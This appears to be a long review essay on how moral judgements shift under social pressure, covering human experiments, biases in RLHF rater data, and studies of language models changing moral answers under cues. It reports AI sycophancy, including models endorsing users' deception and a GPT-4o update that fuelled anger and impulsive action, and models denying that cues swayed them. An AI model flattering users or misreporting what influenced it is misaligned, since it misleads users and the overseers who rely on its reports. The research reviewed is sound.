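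In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Sam Rickless suggested that the order of the cases may affect people's judgements by drawing attention to different features. Somebody who starts with Switch may notice that it only diverts an existing threat, while somebody who starts with Push may notice that both cases involve doing something that kills. Both features could matter morally, so people might be responding to a real reason in either order. Being influenced by order then looks less foolish, but it still isn't harmless, because the questioner decides which reason the person will notice.

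Participants answered an online questionnaire, with nobody to placate and nobody arguing or insisting, so the order probably changed the judgement they held at that moment and not just the one they stated.

### Talking it over

A discussion among equals gives people both reasons and pressure, and either could change their verdicts. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used a design that helps to separate the two. People in groups of four or five privately judged moral dilemmas in which somebody broke a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. They then discussed the dilemmas and gave a joint verdict, and afterwards judged them privately again.

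Groups gave more utilitarian verdicts together than their members gave alone. In the first experiment, the joint verdicts were more utilitarian than the private ones given both before and after the discussion. Most of the extra willingness to accept harm seems to have been limited to the joint verdicts. If the members had heard a good argument for the utilitarian side, it should still have had some effect when they answered alone afterwards.

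Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule feels less stressful in a group. In a second experiment, held online, they also measured anxiety. It fell during and after the discussion, while the joint verdicts again became more utilitarian. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since people may relax in a group for reasons unrelated to their verdict. Sharing responsibility could also make a hard choice easier without changing how anxious anyone feels.

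The result differs from that of *Compromising on Moral Issues*, in which group verdicts moved further towards the view that most members already held and the members' later individual judgements changed too. Both papers find that a group's verdict is not simply the average of its members' judgements. They differ on whether members' own judgements change afterwards, which matters for telling whether the group persuaded its members or only pressured them.

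### Advice from a chatbot

Unlike these conversation partners, an AI model can produce a plausible argument for either side in seconds and doesn't get tired. Most people also have little reason to fear its disapproval, so normative influence is less likely to explain why they follow its moral advice than why they follow a group's. Experiments that put artificial agents in the role of Asch's majority were too flawed to establish how far people conform to such agents, but studies of direct advice are easier to interpret.

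In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed 767 Americans advice from an early version of ChatGPT, which sometimes favoured and sometimes opposed sacrificing one person to save five. The participants then judged the switch or the footbridge case. Their verdicts moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. About 80% said that it had not influenced them. Asch's students also underestimated how much they had yielded, so asking users whether a chatbot sways them is unlikely to reveal much.

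That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and current models may give more consistent advice on such a famous case. But the finding about people does not depend on the model, because participants only read a short text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long conversations, in which a model can answer objections and adapt its arguments to the person.

The advice in that study came with an argument, which might have convinced the participants. The same three researchers checked this in *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025), which compared advice with and without a reason. People followed both equally readily, including when they believed the advice came from a human moral adviser.

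This comparison is the most direct test of whether reasons matter, and it appears to show that they do not. Nobody pressed the participants, so they were not worn down either. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone torn between two bad options may be glad to let someone else decide, and may not look closely at the reasons. That would explain why advice without reasons sways people on the trolley problem, while counterarguments barely change their views on incest, about which hardly anyone feels torn.

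The result seems to conflict with the Duke experiments on online comments, in which reasoned comments moved people more than outraged ones. But both findings could be true if an argument persuades people more than outrage does, yet little more than a verdict given without reasons.

### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence a moral judgement by agreeing with it. *Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of merit, and training on people's preferences contributes to it. It matters most when users describe their own quarrels, because the model receives only one side's account and the user usually hopes to be in the right.

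Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving somebody.

The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

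This evidence differs from responses to a trolley dilemma. The conflicts were real, at least in the live experiment, and participants judged their own conduct. The experiments measured what participants intended to do about the conflict as well as how they rated an act. However, they did not measure actual apologies or follow participants for long enough to see whether they made up with the other person.

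Flattery is hard to classify as either giving someone a good reason or wearing them down. It doesn't tire users with resistance, and a sycophantic model may offer sensible-sounding reasons for its support. Its influence is suspect because the model would have supported them anyway. An adviser's agreement is evidence only if the adviser might have disagreed, so a model that sides with almost everyone gives users almost no information about whether they are right. Participants evidently still treated its agreement as informative.

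An experiment could separate the effect of the model's arguments from that of its approval by giving one group only the supportive arguments, a second only the approval, and a third the same arguments along with the best case for the other party. If approval alone made people as sure of themselves as approval with arguments did, the arguments would be contributing little, as in the trolley experiment. If hearing the other party's case removed the effect, the problem would mainly be what the model had left out.

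## How biased moral judgements enter AI training

AI models learn part of their flattery from people. Developers have people, called *raters*, choose between a model's answers and then train the model on those choices, so anything that influences the choices can also influence the model. Some raters are ordinary users, but many are paid workers who follow instructions and have a manager who checks their results. The experiments described so far mostly tested students and online panels, so their results may not apply to paid raters.

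### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a user says they read their sister's diary because they were worried about her, and asks whether that was wrong. The model writes two answers. Answer A calls it a breach of trust and suggests owning up. Answer B says that anyone who loved her would have done the same. Training then takes three steps:

1. A rater reads both answers and picks the better one.
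2. The developer uses many such picks to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. It learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters pick, and can then score answers no rater has seen.
3. The developer trains the AI model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before.

This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A rater's pick may not match their moral judgement, since they may agree with A about the diary but pick B because it is kinder or better written. Applying the psychology experiments to raters therefore requires assuming that pressure which changes a verdict on an act also changes the choice between two answers about it.

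In a method called *AI feedback*, an AI model now makes some of these comparisons in place of human raters, guided by written principles. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on both kinds of feedback, using human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

Leading developers still use people as well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the later stages of training aimed to align the model with the values in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. But the company also pays workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a training-data summary that Google (2026) published in July both list human-preference data among the material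 for later training. These descriptions give no proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's moral behaviour comes from raters.

AI feedback also depends on human judgement, because people write the principles the AI follows. CBS News describes manuals in which developers set out their preferred ethical stances for human reviewers or AI systems to apply.

### What pressure does to the scores

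Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

**P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)**

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Pressure on the rater adds a term b:

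**P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b)**

This b is the "effect of the situation" from the simple model of a stated answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A deserves a score 0.4 higher than B. Unpressured raters then pick A 60% of the time. If something about the job pushes raters towards B, the comforting answer, with b = −0.8, the gap they act on becomes −0.4 and they pick A only 40% of the time. If half the raters feel this push, A gets 50% of the picks. The reward model is trained only on the picks, so it learns to score the two answers equally.

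The third step can enlarge the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer trains towards high scores. A model that starts out equally likely to give A or B ends up giving A with probability σ(β × learned gap). With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. The last column below uses β = 5.

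| Raters under pressure | Picks for A | Learned gap | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 88% |
| One in ten | 58% | 0.32 | 83% |
| Half | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| All | 40% | −0.40 | 12% |

A 20-point difference between raters with and without pressure has become a 76-point difference between the models. Real training is more complicated than this, and Shapira and colleagues also show that training changes little when the original model hardly ever gives one of the two answers.

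Collecting more ratings does not help here either. When half the raters feel the push, 100 picks give a learned gap of 0, plus or minus about 0.4, so the true value is barely within the margin of error. With 10,000 picks the margin shrinks to 0.04, which excludes the true value, so the developer would confidently but wrongly reject it.

The random changes people make without pressure do less damage, because they shrink the gap but cannot put B ahead unless they affect more than half the picks.

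Companies often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that this check does not remove a bias the raters share, since people under the same pressure may agree closely.

A developer also cannot tell from the picks alone whether raters were under pressure or honestly disagreed. Suppose nobody is under pressure, but half the raters sincerely favour A by 0.4 and the other half favour B by the same amount. A again gets 50% of the picks, and the learned gap is zero. That is a fair average of the raters' views, though it hides their disagreement. In the earlier case, everyone thought A was better, and the training data lost that judgement. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to ask the same raters to choose again under different circumstances. If their picks changed, that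 would show that the circumstances were affecting them.

### Who the raters are

Raters' backgrounds matter mostly because they lead to honest disagreement. Researchers have measured this link in actual raters, though usually in people labelling text as toxic, sexist or offensive rather than people choosing between a chatbot's answers. Sap and co-authors showed in 2022 that raters' identities and beliefs influence which language they label as toxic, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note in their review. Two later datasets of opinions about chatbot conversations, DICES and PRISM, include information about the raters as well as their opinions.

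Later studies suggest that broad categories such as gender and age explain little on their own. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels. Raters' demographics and unexplained error made up the remaining 8%, and neither gender nor age had a significant effect.

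Despite the 92% figure, men and women could differ sharply on borderline tweets. If most tweets are plainly sexist or plainly harmless, nearly everyone will agree on them, and the tweets themselves will explain most of the variation. The majority verdicts of men and women matched on 74% of tweets, and some of the mismatches must be due to chance.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) studies something closer to moral judgement. Ten raters per scenario chose the preferable of two actions, making about 23,000 judgements in total. Every demographic group chose actions showing a given trait at a similar rate, but groups with the same average can still disagree about individual scenarios.

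Raters' moral outlook may predict their labels better than their demographics do. *Who and What?* (2026) split the raters of one international dataset into two halves and looked for characteristics that predicted labels in both. Only the value a rater placed on care, one of the principles in moral foundations theory, did so by itself. About 40% of the effects that survived the analysis were combinations of a rater's characteristics with particular wording. Some patterns, such as one for Egyptian raters and abusive words, appeared in only one half. Since two samples from the same pool of raters can suggest different conclusions about the same group, there is reason to be wary of any single finding of this kind.

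Models also agree with some groups more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, compared models across datasets and found that they agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This doesn't show that the choice of raters caused these differences, because models also learn from text, and some regions supply far more of it than others.

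A rater who cares more than average about suffering, and so labels more comments as offensive, is reporting what they believe. The developer introduces the error by hiring mostly one kind of person and treating their labels as everyone's view. With party loyalty, it is harder to tell whether raters believe their answers. Experiments on voters suggest that Democrats and Republicans would prefer different answers about the same politician's misconduct, but some of that difference could be expressive responding, in which people state a view to support their party without believing it. Applying these findings to paid raters is an inference.

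### Employers and colleagues

An employer can decide the moral question before the rater sees it. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reproduces a Business Insider report about the raters, called tutors, who train xAI's chatbot Grok. The report is based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. One sample prompt, a kind of sacrificial dilemma, was whether it is OK to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The company told tutors in a training document to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to CBS News, the instructions also included a rule that Grok should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not, so someone has to decide which debates those are.

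A tutor who follows such a manual is not necessarily misreporting anything, because the task is to judge which answer fits the rules, not which answer is better. The tutor's choices become misleading if someone later treats them as evidence of what people think. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset called Community Alignment, whose 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were instead told to follow their own opinion and not an external rubric.

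Manuals are only part of an employer's influence. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of companies that label images, found that people at several levels had a say in how to interpret the data, and that the client's wishes carried great weight. The workers were often in vulnerable positions.

The most detailed account of pressure between raters comes from journalism. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an article by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former raters of Google's AI products at the contractor GlobalLogic. When two raters disagreed about an answer, they held a "consensus meeting". One rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital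 or more motivation may sway the group.

Asch's students rarely gave in to a single opponent, but they could go on disagreeing until the session ended, whereas a consensus meeting succeeds only if someone changes their rating. If domineering raters hold the same range of moral views as everyone else, much of the effect of their bullying will cancel out. The data become biased in one direction if the people who win arguments tend to share a view, for instance because they know what the client wants. The report rests on one rater's description, so it shows that such pressure can occur, but not how often it does or how many ratings it changes.

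Google told the Guardian that ratings from its suppliers help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, bullying in these meetings would distort Google's measurements of its models' performance more than the models themselves. Google does train models on human-preference data, but its public descriptions do not make clear who supplies it.

Some raters also worked under time pressure. One of Bansal's interviewees at first had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Another said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Rehren's meta-analysis found no clear effect of time pressure and distraction on judgements about sacrificial dilemmas, so the psychology experiments give little reason to expect hurrying to shift moral verdicts in a particular direction. Hurried raters probably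 make more random mistakes. They may also rely more on how convincing an answer looks, which would bias their ratings.

That risk is greater when the rater knows nothing about the subject. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and leave a note. In Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, one contractor objected that skipping had let someone better qualified take over. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format.

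Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that distress might lead raters who spend their days on violent or abusive material to prefer answers that offer quick emotional comfort. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from choosing between answers. The experiments on stress and disgust give the hypothesis little support, but they do not rule it out, because none of them asked people which of two answers they preferred.

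Many raters could also lose the work easily. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that more than 200 GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. *New Report by AFP*, an article reproduced by Casilli, says that most people who label data are freelancers or on short contracts and have none of the protections of employees. Such workers have a reason to give the answer a reviewer expects. This would be normative influence, and it is plausible given how much Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed when teammates relied on them. But those students were judging the lengths of lines, so applying the result to raters is an inference.

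Companies could measure these effects fairly easily by randomly varying whether raters face a consensus meeting or a strict deadline. Detecting a fall in A's share from 60% to 55% (b = −0.2) would take about 1,500 independent picks with the pressure and 1,500 without. GlobalLogic alone had about 1,500 raters in 2025.

### A label already on the screen

To save time, some companies and researchers show raters an AI model's suggested label and ask them to confirm or correct it. People follow moral advice from a chatbot even when it comes without reasons, so a suggestion could easily sway a rater who is unsure. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people labelled text in a complex, subjective task. It tested whether an AI's suggestions changed how well people thought they understood the task and how much their collective labels overlapped with the AI's.

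Developers use human labels to grade models. If raters judging moral questions drift towards a model's suggestions, and a developer then scores the model against their labels, its moral judgements will seem more accurate than they are, because the labels partly reflect the model's own suggestions.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, the AI's suggestions sometimes caught things that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. The researchers worried that seeing the AI's answer first would anchor people to it, so they showed it only after each person had made an initial judgement.

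When a rater changes a moral judgement, nobody can check afterwards whether they corrected an oversight or gave way. Showing one rater another rater's label raises the same problem. Going by the Polish video-call experiment, unanimous earlier labels might sway about one in six raters who would otherwise have disagreed, though people at work could behave differently.

### Answers that please or persuade

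The answers themselves can put pressure on the rater. Sharma and colleagues studied this using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. A language model described how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' picks, holding the others constant.

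Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters picked, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained the error. The other agreed with the user. The researchers had chosen this second reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

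These crowdworkers could not look anything up, and they chose the agreeing reply when it persuaded them, which is informational influence. The reply was not flattering them, because they did not hold the misconception themselves. The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time.

Optimising for that reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, some forms of sycophancy declined. Models were also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' choices cannot be the only cause.

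Shapira and colleagues explain how training can make a model either more or less sycophantic. When the user is wrong, light training makes the model more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user have a higher average score than answers that correct them. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this depends on the average *log-odds* that agreement beats correction, not on how often it wins. Suppose agreement gets 55% of picks in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth. The log-odds are +0.20 nine times and −2.94 once, which averages to −0.11. Training then favours correction, because the strong rejection of agreement in one comparison outweighs its narrow wins in the other nine.

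To see how often reward models favour agreement, they tested public ones on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. However, these questions had known answers. To run the test on moral questions, researchers would first have to agree on which moral views are mistaken.

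*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) includes moral claims. The Meta team had an AI model grade how far each answer validated the user in three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers from competing models. The grader also judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts matched those of human labellers on about 92% of test items.

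The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

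In many pairs, both answers were equally validating. In the rest, raters picked the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is reasonable, since a good answer to someone who is right will usually agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters just like flattery.

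The bottom row is the most relevant to moral judgement. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured answers that did not. The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a result near that minimum could be off by about 15 points. Still, a 26-point gap between the two groups is hard to explain by chance alone. The grader also made a moral judgement in deciding which claims were invalid.

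The datasets differ in who the raters were, what they were told and which answers they saw, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that one cause is *author coupling*, in which the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Someone who wrote to a chatbot about their own quarrel may like the supportive answer because it flatters them, or because they sincerely hold the mistaken view it supports. Either reason is less likely to apply to an independent rater. The conjecture fits Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, but Community Alignment's raters also wrote some of their own questions and showed almost no preference for supportive answers.

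An episode at OpenAI is consistent with the idea. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2025), which came from the same users the model was flattering. OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought their combination might have caused the problem, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

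### When an AI does the rating

An AI judge can reward flattery if its instructions favour it, even though it has no manager or colleagues to please. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by writing grading instructions for an AI judge that either emphasised or played down a desirable-sounding value, such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well under each version. After 1,000 training steps, the versions that emphasised a value had produced inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often than those that played it down.

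This result is close to a worst case, because the researchers deliberately chose 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy from a list of 3,602. Values drawn at random pushed the model in both directions. The effect is also small, and a larger model might respond differently.

But the experiment does establish that a well-meant principle can bias AI training, as a pressured rater can. The people who write such principles also have employers and colleagues, and no study described here has examined how those affect what they write. Their errors would also spread further than a rater's, because a badly worded principle affects every comparison the AI judge makes, while a rater who gives way in a meeting changes one label.

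## Moral judgements of AI models under the same pressures

Developers often test a model's moral judgement by asking each question once, in neutral wording, and comparing the answers with human verdicts. Users seldom ask that way. They say which answer they hope for, mention their job, cite experts or object to the first reply. If this changes a model's answers, its score on neutral questions poorly predicts the advice users will get.

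Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times without earlier attempts affecting its answers. This lets them measure how much the answers vary without pressure. But nobody knows whether a model has anything like a judgement separate from the answers it states, so these experiments only measure changes in those answers.

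### Experts and majorities

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options, A and B. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection of everyday scenarios that people had labelled. The models answered each question on its own and then with a note above it. In the strongest expert note, the models read that "leading experts definitively state that Option {X} is the only correct answer". Other notes cited a majority of respondents, and none of the notes gave a reason.

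The notes came in two kinds, three strengths and two directions, and the models answered under three sets of instructions. This produced 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses in all.

A "helpful" note pointed towards the benchmark's answer, and a "misleading" note pointed away from it. Kim and Flanigan divided the rate at which helpful notes corrected wrong answers by the rate at which misleading notes overturned right ones. A ratio above 1 means helpful notes worked more often. The table gives the results for the strongest notes.

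| Model | Factual answers right at first | Factual ratio | Moral answers right at first | Right moral answers overturned | Wrong moral answers corrected | Moral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 0.92 |
| Mistral-24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.01 |
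| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 38.2% | 36.5% | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 67.9% | 62.2% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 11.5% | 12.5% | 1.11 |
| Mean | 69.1% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones. The evidence for the factual claim is weak. Three models with ratios above 2 pull up the mean factual ratio of 1.58, while three others have ratios below 1. The difference between the factual and moral ratios is barely significant on a one-sided test (p = .049). The paper also reports that misleading notes overturned more moral than factual answers in all nine models, but its figures show this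 for only seven.

The instructions affected how often the models changed their answers. When they had to reason briefly before answering, misleading notes overturned 51% of right moral answers and helpful notes corrected 51% of wrong ones. When the instructions told them not to conform to outside consensus without evidence, the figures fell to 16% and 17%.

### Why the moral ratio was bound to be near 1

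The models got 50.3% of the moral questions right before they saw any note, about what guessing would achieve. If the labels are unrelated to a model's answers, the helpful and misleading notes put it in the same situation. When a model answers A and the label is also A, the misleading note tells it that experts prefer B. When it answers A and the label is B, the helpful note tells it the same thing. Whether a note counts as helpful or misleading is then effectively random, so the two rates should be about equal however good or bad the model's moral judgement is.

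The factual results fit this account. The two models closest to guessing on factual questions have ratios of 1.05 and 0.97, and the ratio tends to rise with accuracy. But a model can have a high ratio without assessing the note. If it is less certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones, it will give up the wrong ones more easily.

When a model's accuracy is at chance, we would expect a ratio near 1. This is not guaranteed, because the model could still be less certain when it disagrees with the label.

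Kim and Flanigan checked whether ambiguous questions explained this result by keeping only those on which at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. The moral ratio stayed near 1, at 0.94. Their counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions passed this filter, compared with about 360 expected from random answering. A more basic problem is that the models' answers to these questions matched the labels only 51% of the time, even though the models mostly agreed with one another.

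The test may have been faulty. The labels may have been attached to the wrong options, or the questions may not have made clear what A and B meant, so the models defaulted to the same letter.

These models probably know more about everyday morality than their scores in Kim and Flanigan's experiment suggest. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored below 50% in that experiment, but *JETHICS* (2025) reports 94.3% for GPT-4o and 91.4% for GPT-4o-mini on the commonsense questions of a Japanese counterpart to the ETHICS dataset. On ETHICS itself, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, got 96% of individual justice items and 92.5% of deontology items right. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports 93.7% for GPT-4 on the virtue items.

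These tests used different samples and sometimes showed the model worked examples first, which tends to raise scores. But GPT-4 scored 93.7% on the virtue items without examples, so a lack of them is unlikely to explain the overall score of 50%.

The share of answers that changed doesn't depend on the labels. A one-line note that gave no reason changed between 10% and 68% of the moral answers counted as right, depending on the model. But if the options were unclear, following the note was sensible. The models are also old (GPT-4o came out in 2024), so even a sound version of this experiment would provide little evidence about current ones.

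### Pressure on questions without a right answer

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. Each model chose with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other, a design that needs no labels. Some cues stated the user's preference or cited a survey, and one appealed to emotion by saying "It would make me really happy if you favored" that group. Another kind of cue gave the model three examples of somebody choosing the smaller group.

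The models, tested with and without reasoning, were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and two others. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, while asking again without a cue changed it by 1.1 points. The effects were similar in size on a test of social stereotypes (17.7 points) and on everyday dilemmas (12.3 points).

Some cues backfired, with 18% of the significant effects on the life-saving questions going against the cue. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the figure was 75%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination when a cue backfired, which may explain why it did. Blandfort and colleagues also asked models afterwards whether anything had tried to influence them. In 78% of the backfires, the model identified the cue correctly but denied that it had made a difference. Models' reports of whether pressure changed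 their answers are therefore about as unreliable as people's.

Neutral questions don't always reveal these tendencies. In 44% of the cases where a model seemed even-handed between two groups, it was easier to push towards one than the other.

On the life-saving questions, reasoning cut the effect of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play by about 65% on average, but it more than tripled the effect of the three examples. The models seem to have used the examples as clues to what the task required. On the stereotype questions, reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure much less.

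### Distance, source and allies

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, based their three studies on classic experiments with people. They gave 78 dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every model except Sonnet, they could measure the probability of each answer and so detect a shift even when the most likely answer stayed the same.

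In the first study, each model was reminded of its answer and then given an argument for a different one. The models' average answers moved 30–50% of the way to the new position when it was one or two points away, but only 7–24% when it was four or more points away. A user might therefore shift a model's answer further by arguing for a series of small changes, but the study didn't test this because each trial contained only one argument.

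The second study adapts for AI models the clipboard trick that reversed people's recorded answers. The researchers falsely told a model that a certain position was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o then favoured that position over its real one 91% of the time when it was presented as GPT-4o's own, 44% when presented as the user's and 17% when presented as another AI's. The newest models accepted a false answer as their own less often, at 12% for GPT-5.4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max.

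Most of the effect came from the word "your" in "your previous answer". When the researchers then argued for the models' real positions, seven of the eight models still preferred the one falsely attributed to them in 26–47% of the cases where they had accepted it. The second prompt repeated the false claim, so this result doesn't show that a false memory lasts.

In the third study, seven of the models answered, read arguments from three other copies of themselves, and answered again. Five became more confident in their first answer even when two copies disagreed with it and one agreed. Asch's students also resisted the majority far better when they had an ally. But here the ally also gave an argument, so the number of supporters was not the only thing that changed.

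Wang and Koch conclude that more capable models are more independent. When all three copies disagreed with a model's first answer, its confidence in that answer ended below 50% in 41.5% of trials for the five more capable models, compared with 91.5% for the other two. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this conclusion, because the probability it assigned to its first answer fell by 0.38 in these trials, about as much as for the two weaker models (0.36 and 0.39).

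The researchers also think the effect of distance is specific to moral questions, because it mostly disappeared on factual ones. However, they used only 17 factual questions and kept only those on which the model was already fairly sure of the right answer. Its firmness on these easy questions is therefore not evidence that it responds differently to factual and moral questions.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max are among the newest models in any of these experiments, and developers have released stronger ones since.

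### The user's profession

A user can also affect a model's moral answers without pushing for a particular one. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each one, the user talked about work for four turns as a member of one of 20 professions, such as judge, teacher or debt collector, without expressing a moral opinion. The user then asked how wrong one of ten acts was on a scale from 0 to 100.

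The models rated killing near the top of the scale whoever was asking. For breaking the law, GPT-4.1-mini's average rating differed by 36 points between the professions that got the most lenient and the harshest ratings, and Gemini's differed by 22. Ratings were low when the person asking was a community organiser and high when they were a repossession agent or a debt collector.

This result is hard to interpret because the acts were described without details. A model may take "breaking the law" to mean an unauthorised march after talking to a community organiser, but fraud after talking to a debt collector. Its standards could be the same in both conversations. Describing one specific crime would have shown whether the model's standards changed or only its interpretation of the phrase.

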